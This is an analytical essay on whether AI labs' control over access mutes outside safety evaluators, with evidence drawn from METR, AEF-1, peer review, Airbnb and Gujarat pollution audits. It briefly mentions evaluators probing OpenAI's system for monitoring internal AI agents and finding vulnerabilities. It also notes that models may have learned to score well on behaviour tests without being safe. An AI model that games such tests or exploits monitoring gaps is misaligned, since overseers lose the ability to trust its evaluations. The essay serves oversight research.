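1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Labs shouldn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on what they find.
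2. Labs should embed several organisations with different views and expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the lab's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to talk directly to the lab's board. The lab may redact material only through a time-limited process, to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
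4. Labs shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can rely on whatever they conclude.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees, apart from the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

The ban on retaliation is the condition aimed most directly at muting. In the critic's rule, it would lower q, the chance that speaking ends the relationship. A lawsuit or a cancelled grant is fairly easy to recognise as retaliation, but it is much harder to show that a lab declined to renew an invitation because of a harsh report, since the lab can say its priorities have changed or it wants a fresh perspective. The condition about embedding a variety of organisations even gives the lab a respectable reason to replace one evaluator with another.

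That condition would still help readers if the organisations had different reasons to speak or stay silent. But when five evaluators all hope to return to the same lab, their silence provides almost no evidence, as with the five critics who shared a motive.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator the same month: Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty, and had said in the same announcement that such an arrangement shouldn't work this way. The arrangement resembles the issuer-pays model in credit ratings, in which the company issuing a bond pays the agency that rates it.

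Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the labs feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source described possible precautions, such as having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

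Both precautions could make evaluators less candid, even if the labs want them only for security. An employee who would admit a problem in private may not do so in front of a colleague, and the open letter had asked for candid one-on-one conversations. The ban on working at two labs would make each evaluator more dependent on one of them. Suppose a lab's cooperation is worth 10 a year to an evaluator that also has a team at a second lab. If the first lab drops it, the evaluator can recover 8 of the 10 by expanding its work at the second, so v, the yearly value of the relationship over the next best alternative, is only 2. With a one-in-five chance of losing the first lab and δ = 0.9, the expected loss from speaking is 3.6. That is less than the earlier benefit of 5, so the evaluator publishes. If the ban forces it to start again elsewhere and it can recover only 3, v is 7 and the expected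 loss is 12.6, so it doesn't publish.

The labs' position seems to have changed during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after promising independence, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

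Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

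Anthropic's answer seems to describe its practice better than its contracts. It had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, but it could still veto the review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced its new terms, and that they expect different terms in future. Anthropic didn't use the veto. But a veto can affect what a report says even if the lab never uses it, because an evaluator who knows that the lab can block the whole report has a reason to leave out the paragraph most likely to provoke it.

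On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as evaluators. It said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI announced the first phase of its own embedded assessments in November.

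Government evaluators can need a lab's cooperation even though they don't need its money. In November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had yet to give pre-release access to the UK's AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The agreement was voluntary, so the institute couldn't insist. It had barely begun to publish findings, so the labs were probably not punishing it for criticism. But its staff could see how easily a lab might withhold a model, and they would have good reason to remember this when writing a harsh report. The institute has since tested many models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

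### AEF-1 and its critics

The open letter recommends AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the forum published in December 2025, as an example of terms that labs and evaluators could adopt. METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already started using it. It includes a checklist that evaluators publish with their results. Bak-Coleman argues that its rules on independence are full of loopholes.

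| Clause | Requirement | Gap that Bak-Coleman points out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The lab has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | One of the lab's competitors could have such control |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses relevant potential conflicts of interest | The rules are too soft on family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | A competitor can keep its stake |
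| 2.4(5) | The evaluator says whether staff on the evaluation also work for the lab or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

Journals commonly ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives two cases that such a rule might have caught. One researcher consulted for OpenAI, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Another left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his recent job at OpenAI.

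A past job is weaker evidence that an evaluator is muting criticism than the prospect of a future one. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, resent them, or know where to look for problems. They may also still own shares, which would matter more than the past job.

One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a role, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR itself disclosed the talks, along with the fact that the evaluator declined a job offer and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work, as Bot Mutiny reports.

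Bak-Coleman is right that the specific question misses pending offers, and METR answered it correctly. But the general clause on potential conflicts seems to cover an offer, and METR didn't use the narrow question as an excuse to hide one, though a less scrupulous evaluator might. The colleague's review is only a partial safeguard, because a reviewer can notice an overly kind sentence but will struggle to notice a question the evaluator never asked in an interview. The Moody's analysts in Kempf's study were generally more accurate than their colleagues, but not on their future employers' deals. In METR's case, the possible employer was the only company under assessment.

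Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's influence is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake biased Goodfire, it would probably be too harsh on OpenAI, like the bank analysts who issued gloomy forecasts for their clients' competitors. Hoping for another invitation from OpenAI would make Goodfire more lenient, but readers can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

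US heart associations handle such conflicts of interest more strictly when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the recommendations affected by that conflict but can't vote on them. AI evaluators would find this rule hard to follow because many of them have worked with several labs.

Many of Bak-Coleman's other objections concern money and personal ties. In his first article, he traced how people who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the forum's members, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic organisation linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded oil companies' evaluators.

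SE Gyges makes the same argument about METR in particular. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

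These ties could reduce public trust even if they never changed a report, which Bak-Coleman says is much of his point. He quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would trust it less. But the ties are weak evidence of muting, because a donor two steps away can't easily reward a mild report, and nobody has shown that these donors wanted one. As lukeprog said of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the funder may even want more criticism of the labs.

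The evaluators have said little in reply. After the first article, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1, which he then criticized in his second article. AEF-1 answers the charge that the evaluators had no rules, but not the charge about donors. But METR has never claimed to be much like a bank supervisor. Its staff had earlier tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the labs and would tell the public about anything alarming.

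Bak-Coleman's most important objection is that AEF-1 can't address the influence labs have over present evaluations because they control future access. A better disclosure form wouldn't solve this. Disclosure helps readers tell conflicted evaluators from unconflicted ones, but nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back, so nearly all of them would disclose the same conflict. As long as a lab chooses its own evaluators and no law requires an audit, it can decline to invite one back.

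Disclosure also has to come in time. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper that day, but few people noticed until a LessWrong post drew attention to it in January 2025. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

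A contract caused that silence, so it isn't a case of muting, although Epoch AI may have accepted the condition because it wanted the contract. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. Differences in model version, computing power and problem set could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI still published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, which had funded it, but other people could repeat the test, and by then the funding was public and critics were watching.

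### Redactions and the price of complaining

Some of a lab's legitimate secrets are also the best evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Details of a new training method, for instance, could help a rival build a stronger model, but they might also show how soon AI could do most of a lab's research.

Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

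This judgement involved a lot of uncertainty. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The main calculation gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

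An evaluator who wanted to please a lab could have chosen a convenient figure from such a range, and few outsiders could have shown that it was wrong. If the gain and loss of reputation are the same as in the stock analyst's example, an evaluator benefits on average from flattering the lab whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Redactions lower that chance, though they don't make an evaluator more eager to please.

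METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. As Brinsa describes, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two." An evaluator very afraid of losing access could easily have left that remark out.

An evaluator can say publicly that a lab has redacted too much, but the lab may resent it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is unusually good evidence for the second and third premises, because METR was describing its own incentive in the same report where that incentive applied. It doesn't show that METR gave in. METR might have objected more strongly without the worry about access, or it might have mentioned the worry because it was determined not to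 give in.

Publishing more evidence would reduce how much readers have to trust the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks it is too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Labs also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

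If she is right, an evaluator's verdict on such a risk is more like a stock recommendation than an earnings forecast, no matter how much access the evaluator had. Embedding an evaluator gives it better information, but may also make the relationship more valuable and leave readers with less they can check.

### Access after unfavourable reports

If labs punish criticism, evaluators who publish plainly unfavourable reports should tend to lose access. The clearest example of such a report is METR's May 2026 review, in which METR said that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to faults in the staff survey and to the lack of attention to the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on.

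METR also published two versions of this review. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its comments, so it wrote an updated review to fit the changes, but it recommended that people read the original. This is a useful precaution, because if METR had published only the updated version, readers would have seen a milder review of a better report and might never have learned how weak the first report was.

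METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR hadn't verified this.

| Unfavourable report | What happened to access afterwards |
|---|---|
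| METR on Anthropic's case about automated research, May 2026 | METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August, and six had employee-like access by October |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | No reported loss of access |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration and redactions, November 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | A weak test, since any customer could use the released model |

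Anthropic gave METR much more access within months of a damaging review. This counts against the idea that labs reliably shut out their critics, and it should make other evaluators who saw it less afraid to criticize. But in those same months Amodei made a public promise about evaluators, and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that included a pledge to work with independent ones. Dropping the best-known evaluator just then would have looked terrible. METR's criticism might have made Anthropic less keen to invite it back, though not nearly enough to make Anthropic refuse.

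Anthropic did narrow METR's access once during the embedded work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR hadn't reached a conclusion yet, so Anthropic can't have been punishing it for one. Anthropic may have worried about what METR would find, about confidentiality, or just about the time involved. Whatever its motive, a lab that drops a check can avoid criticism that the results might have supported.

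The list of reports would also omit the cases that matter most, such as an evaluator that softened its report to protect its access, or one that quarrelled with a lab over a draft and never published. METR, which wrote most of these reports, can also survive a quarrel better than a small organisation that depends on one lab's contract. Anthropic's sign-off rights apply to new firms, which probably have the most to lose from offending it.

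Labs may also want evaluators who sometimes criticise them, because silence from a candid evaluator reassures readers much more than silence from a muted one. A lab that is confident in its safety claim should therefore prefer a candid evaluator, while a lab that suspects its claim is flawed should prefer a muted one. If this reasoning is right, q depends on how worried the lab is, and evaluators are most likely to lose access when they have found something serious.

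METR's reviews are also gentler in their verdicts than in their details. In both May and November, METR disputed part of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. Stock analysts who wanted to please managers were likewise generous mainly in their overall recommendations. However, METR gave specific reasons in May for accepting the conclusion, and the risk may in fact have been low. A reviewer with the same evidence and no hope of another invitation could help settle whether that hope softened METR's verdicts.

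For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a public report and a private one for each of the four labs. The labs could approve which confidential evidence appeared in public, but METR says they had no editorial control. Someone with access to both versions could set aside whatever the labs had removed and count the criticisms that METR made only in private. The count would probably be too low, because each private report also goes to a lab that METR hopes to work with again. But a harsh private report embarrasses a lab much less than a public one, so any difference would still be informative.

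## Remedies that hide the critic or fix the moment of publication

An evaluator could publish a harsh report more safely if the lab couldn't tell who wrote it, or couldn't respond until after publication. She would depend on the lab just as much, but the lab would find it harder to punish her. In the critic's rule, these remedies mostly lower q, the chance that speaking ends the relationship. Scientific journals, a holiday-rental website and the software industry have tried versions of them.

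### Reviewers who have to sign

Journals can test the effect of anonymity by choosing at random which reviewers get it. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues reported such a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999). In early 1998 they sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. They asked one to be named to the paper's authors and promised the other anonymity. If a reviewer declined, they found a replacement.

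Of the reviewers asked to reveal their names, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. Editors who didn't know which reviews were anonymous gave both kinds almost the same score for quality, 3.09 and 3.06 out of 5. Among papers with a clear recommendation from both reviewers, named reviewers favoured publishing 56% and anonymous reviewers 51%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that signing makes reviewers much more lenient, with a gap of up to 19 percentage points.

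*The academic impact of Open Science* also covers a later trial at a psychiatry journal, which found a much bigger difference. The journal asked its reviewers whether they would be willing to sign, and about three quarters agreed. It then randomly chose which of their reviews would carry a name. Reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones. The effect on reviewers in general could be larger still, since those who most disliked signing had refused to take part.

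The signed reviews in the psychiatry trial were more courteous than the unsigned ones and scored slightly higher for quality, partly because they discussed the papers' methods and presentation more fully. Reviewers who signed seem to have softened their verdicts while giving at least as much detail.

But the anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh. Reviewers spent over 20 minutes longer on signed reviews, and some may have found merits they would have missed in a hurry. Neither trial established which papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell how much of the leniency was muted criticism rather than fairness.

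Reviewers can also withhold criticism by refusing to review. If a reviewer sees that a paper is bad but declines because she would have to sign, the journal gets none of her criticism. The BMJ trial can't show how often this happened. Nine of the 44 people who declined a signed review said their main reason was that they opposed open review on principle, which is different from fearing the authors. The BMJ later told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on its website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), this had no important effect on review quality but may have reduced the number of willing reviewers.

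### Reviewers who can choose

Some journals let reviewers decide whether to sign. Fox (2021), in *Which peer reviewers voluntarily reveal their identity to authors?*, examined more than 4,000 reviews at one of them, Functional Ecology, from 2003 to 2005 and 2013 to 2015. Reviewers signed only 5.6% of them. On a scale from 1 to 4, signed reviews rated papers nearly half a point higher than unsigned ones, according to Times Higher Education's *Identifying reviewers weakens peer review, study suggests*. van Sambeek and Lakens (2021), in *Reviewers' Decision to Sign Reviews is Related to Their Recommendation*, also found that signed reviews tended to be more favorable, based on about 16,000 reviews at two other journals.

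One explanation is that generous people like to sign their names, but few of Fox's reviewers signed every review, which means many were deciding case by case. Another is that authors had suggested some of the reviewers. Tenn (2021) reports in *Revealing Peer Reviewer Identities Could Introduce Bias* that these reviewers were three times as likely to sign, and they may have liked the papers more anyway. Fox says his analysis can't separate cause from effect.

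The pattern of who signed their reviews fits the critic's rule fairly well. Reviewers who called themselves "professor" were 1.6 times as likely to sign as those who used "Dr", and junior researchers usually have more to lose by signing. Men were 1.8 times as likely to sign as women. Fox thinks compulsory signing would discourage people who expect discrimination from reviewing, and would make the remaining reviewers less critical.

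Optional anonymity can protect critics, but it still lets reviewers earn a lab's goodwill by signing their praise and publishing their complaints anonymously. The protection can also fail. Suppose a lab invites ten researchers to assess a safety claim, and seven publish signed, favourable assessments. If three hostile assessments then appear without names, the lab knows that the three remaining researchers wrote them. To protect those three, the other seven have to stay anonymous too.

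### The Omega critiques

In 2023 two people posted long critiques of AI safety organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Omega. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* they described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience and a non-technical member of the community. They would have liked to sign their names, but didn't think it would be "a wise move professionally speaking". They also said that much of the criticism of these organisations happened in private, where junior people couldn't hear it.

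Omega first criticised Redwood Research, the nonprofit that later tested OpenAI's monitoring. They thought its research was underwhelming for an organisation with about $21 million in funding, and that its work culture was burning people out. They had shown Redwood a draft, and Redwood had privately disagreed with part of what they wrote about its culture. After publication, a commenter called Nate, apparently Redwood's chief executive, objected to a $20 million figure in the post. Omega clarified the post and suggested that people use $14 million, the part that paid for Redwood's own operations. Jacob Steinhardt, an academic who advised Redwood, defended the ability of one of its leaders, and some of the critique's contributors changed their minds about him. This is roughly how criticism should work, and it didn't require anyone to know who had written the post.

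The second critique, of the London start-up Conjecture, went worse. It argued that most of Conjecture's research was poor and alleged that the company had misrepresented itself to funders and policymakers. Conjecture called the post "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and asked for a rewrite. It complained that it couldn't respond properly because the post referred to private conversations but obscured the details. Omega said its sources had asked for confidentiality.

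Readers could check the funding figures and Conjecture's research, but not what an unnamed source had told an unnamed author about a meeting with investors. As one commenter pointed out, readers also couldn't rely on any trust the authors had earned under their real names. An anonymous opinion that a lab's safeguards are inadequate has the same weakness.

Anonymity also removes a reason to be careful, since an anonymous critic who is wrong keeps her reputation. In the earlier example, a critic could notice 24 of the 30 flaws in 100 safety claims. Suppose anonymity makes her completely candid but also leads her to attack one sound claim in ten.

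| Critic | Flaws exposed | False alarms | Flaws left hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, muted three quarters of the time | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Anonymous and slightly reckless | 24 | 7 | 6 |

About 77% of the anonymous critic's attacks are right. Accepting the errors seems worthwhile if somebody can check the attacks, but less so if each false alarm delays a product or damages someone's career.

Conjecture also tried to identify the post's sources. It thought most of the post relied on discussions it had held in August 2022 with a grantmaking fund's team and about 15 other people who helped distribute the fund's money. It concluded that either one of the authors had taken part or someone had leaked the discussions to them. Omega denied this and said over 90% of the post came from public information and the authors' own impressions. However, it removed a reference to one conversation and some details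 of Conjecture's growth plans.

Whoever was right, the dispute shows how quickly people in a small field can narrow down who an anonymous critic might be. For the critic in the earlier example, signing meant an expected loss of 18. If she publishes anonymously and the lab has a chance i of identifying her, her expected loss is 18i. Suppose giving up the credit lowers b, her private benefit from speaking, from 5 to 3. She should then publish anonymously only if i is at most one in six.

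If 15 people had access to the evidence and the lab can only guess, i is one in 15 and she publishes. But readers want to know whether she is qualified, so she adds that she is a technical researcher with over four years' experience. If only three of the 15 fit that description, i is one in three and the expected loss is 6. She has to either leave out her qualifications, which makes her easier to dismiss, or not publish. The other two people who fit the description may also suffer for something they didn't write.

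Anonymous work is unrewarding in other ways. The Redwood critique took at least 50 hours to write, and its authors found it hard to recruit others for unpaid, anonymous work that might attract a lot of hostility. In *Omega's Shortform*, one of them wrote that the response to the Conjecture post had been hard to take, and that commenters might have phrased things differently if they had known who they were talking to. A reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques replied that he had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns over Conjecture, and offered to help with future critiques.

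*Against anonymous hit pieces*, a reply on the same forum, argued that accused organisations should be able to face their accusers. It pointed out that Omega had warned readers that its authors might have something to gain, but had not said what. The writer suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. A commenter noticed that the writer had also used a throwaway account, and took this as a sign that people feared the consequences of criticism more than he had expected. The writer saw no inconsistency and offered to go through such checks if somebody set them up.

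The panel is a good idea, and it resembles what journals already do. A journal keeps a reviewer anonymous to the author, but the editor knows who she is, chose her for her expertise, and can ignore her if she is careless. A panel could vouch for a critic's qualifications without publishing details that would identify her. But she would have to trust its members to keep her identity secret, and in AI safety some of them would probably have friends at the lab.

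Omega criticised AI safety organisations anonymously, but this didn't really test anonymity as a way to criticise safety claims. The critiques were about the research, management and culture of Redwood and Conjecture, which were much smaller than the frontier labs. Omega planned to write about Anthropic next.

Anonymity would work for a researcher who finds a fault in a public system card, because hundreds of people could have written her criticism. It can't hide an embedded evaluator, since the lab knows which organisation it let in. An evaluation organisation could still publish its reports without saying who wrote which part. The lab could then punish the organisation, but would find it harder to hold a particular criticism against someone who later applied for a job. At Moody's, by contrast, Clarkson could find out from the banks which analysts were difficult.

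### Publishing both reviews at once

Hosts and guests on Airbnb, a website for short-term rentals, review each other after a stay. If a guest's review appears first, the host can read it and respond to a complaint with one of his own. Holtz and Fradkin explain in *Tit for Tat?* that a bad review can make it harder to use such a platform in future. A guest who expects retaliation may therefore leave out a complaint about a broken shower. She may also praise the host in the hope that he will praise her.

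Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested a way to prevent this in a large experiment on Airbnb. The website showed one group's reviews as soon as they were submitted and hid the other group's until both sides had written theirs.

Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favours, so ratings fell. It also led people to write more reviews, perhaps because some were curious about what the other side had said and others wanted their own review to appear.

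The experiment is useful evidence about muting because it changed only the timing of the reviews, and everyone still knew who had written each one. People became less generous, which suggests that some of the earlier praise had depended on what the other person might write back.

AI labs could do the same when they test each other's models. Suppose a lab would gain 8 by reporting a serious fault in a rival's model, but would lose 10 when the rival retaliated in its own report. The lab would then stay quiet. If both labs give their reports to a third party before either can read the other's, the rival can't add anything in revenge, so the lab reports the fault.

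Simultaneous release removes an immediate penalty for speaking from the critic's rule but changes q much less. A guest seldom stays with the same host again, while labs and evaluators often want to work together the following year. If the rival can also cancel a joint project worth 30 after reading the report, the lab still stays quiet. Simultaneous release also does little for an evaluator reviewing a lab, because the lab can read the report on publication day and decline to renew the invitation a month later.

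OpenAI and Anthropic came close to simultaneous release when they published their tests of each other's models in August 2025. But OpenAI had already seen some of Anthropic's findings, so it could have adjusted its own wording in response. There is no sign that it did, though a sealed exchange would have ruled out the possibility.

Sealing the reports prevents each lab from reading the other's draft and pointing out honest mistakes, such as a test in an unsuitable format. The labs could exchange factual corrections after both reports were locked and publish them alongside the original text. METR did something similar when it published both its original review of Anthropic's report and an updated one. The reports also need a deadline, or a lab that expected bad news could keep it hidden by never finishing its own report.

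### Setting the date in advance

People who find flaws in software face a similar problem. If a researcher publishes a flaw at once, criminals may exploit it before the maker can fix it. If she tells only the maker, the maker may do nothing and ask her to keep waiting. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not the fix is ready.

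A deadline could also make critics more candid. If a researcher gives every company 90 days, a lab has less reason to feel insulted when the researcher publishes on the ninetieth day, so q should fall. The researcher also doesn't have to keep refusing polite requests for a little more time. A date set in advance would have exposed the bank analysts who delayed bad news about larger banks' clients.

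The researcher may find it easier to promise publication before she knows what she will find. Suppose that a reputation for publishing every result is worth 5 to her. There is a 24% chance that the safety claim has a flaw and she notices it, and publishing the flaw would mean an expected loss of 18. Before she starts, she expects to lose about 4.3 on average by promising, which is less than 5, so she makes the promise. If she then finds a flaw, keeping the promise means an expected loss of 18, so she would rather break it. A publication deadline only works if she can't easily extend it, perhaps because somebody else holds the report and will publish it on the day.

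AI researchers have wanted clearer rules of this kind for some time. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to look for weaknesses in ordinary software, said that security testing had rules about whom to tell and when. He had no such procedure for AI flaws, and he usually wrote a paper and put it online. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that he wasn't sure whom to warn about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. Both the developer and every company that uses the model need to know about such a flaw.

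At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, presented a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. It would include fuller documentation of each model, automatic checks of reported flaws and a way to settle disputes. Its scope would change as people found new uses for AI. Other speakers wanted legal protection for outside testers, which would lower L, the legal cost of speaking, in the critic's rule.

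The process for settling disputes would matter a lot for safety claims. A software maker can usually reproduce a flaw and agree that it exists. But if a critic says that a staff survey is too small to support a low risk rating, the lab may answer that the survey was only one piece of evidence. AI models also behave unpredictably, so a tester may get a dangerous answer that the lab can't reproduce. If the deadline passes before the two sides agree, the critic should be able to publish her objection with the lab's reply.

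Criticism of a safety claim often can't wait as long as a report of a software flaw. A critic who gave a lab 90 days to respond might publish after the lab had released the model and started to replace it. For an unreleased model, a deadline before the planned release would make more sense, because the criticism could still affect the decision to release it. The critic can withhold instructions that would help an attacker and still say that the safeguard failed and how serious she thinks the failure is.

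Parts of this approach already appear in work on AI safety claims. For example, OpenAI said it had made fixes after METR and Redwood tested its monitoring. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked for time limits on redactions, which would stop a lab from using a temporary secret to hide a criticism permanently. But a lab that dislikes the on-schedule reports still doesn't have to invite the evaluator back, and it can look for one who is willing to wait.

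## Remedies that change who pays, who chooses and who can be hired

An evaluator has much less to gain by pleasing a lab that neither picks nor pays her. The strongest test of this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factory pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, many highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. Strict rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the state regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports. But a firm with a reputation for leniency could easily find new clients, and factories often paid less for an audit than all the required measurements would have cost.

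Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system on about half of 473 factories for two years. It had four parts:

1. A lottery decided which firm audited each factory.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
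4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

At factories under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report such false readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The old system's false readings therefore came mainly from its incentives rather than from a shortage of auditors able to report honestly.

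The factories in the new system also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was only slightly too high. The share of readings actually within the limit hardly changed.

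Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. With only 473 factories, the researchers couldn't have tested the parts separately with much precision. They also expected some parts not to work without the others. A factory could secretly top up the auditor's fixed fee if nobody checked the readings. Even with checks, auditors known for leniency would attract more clients if factories still chose their auditors. Reported pollution at these factories jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else might have changed at the same time.

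The higher fee also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from less muting. Some auditors under the old system probably skipped measurements because nobody was paying for them. Covering their costs could have made their reports more accurate even if they had never worried about upsetting a client.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if it ran longer. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials can't influence who audits whom. The new guidelines also included random checks, as well as fees that auditors and factories can't negotiate, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

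Checking a fifth of AI evaluations may not be enough to deter flattery. In the stock analyst's example, flattery was worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10%. A 20% chance of a check would deter it if every check exposed the flattery, as repeating a pollution measurement might. But suppose an AI evaluator accepts weak safeguards, and a second evaluator would contradict her only a third of the time because experts can reasonably disagree. Her chance of getting caught would be under 7%, so flattery would be worthwhile again. A regulator would have to check more than 30% of such verdicts to deter it, and each check would require the lab to give another team access.

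### Rules for stock analysts

The US first tried to make analysts less dependent on managers' favours. From October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure banned companies from sharing important information with only selected analysts or investors. Chen and Matsumoto found signs that companies punished critical analysts by telling them less before the ban, but not after it.

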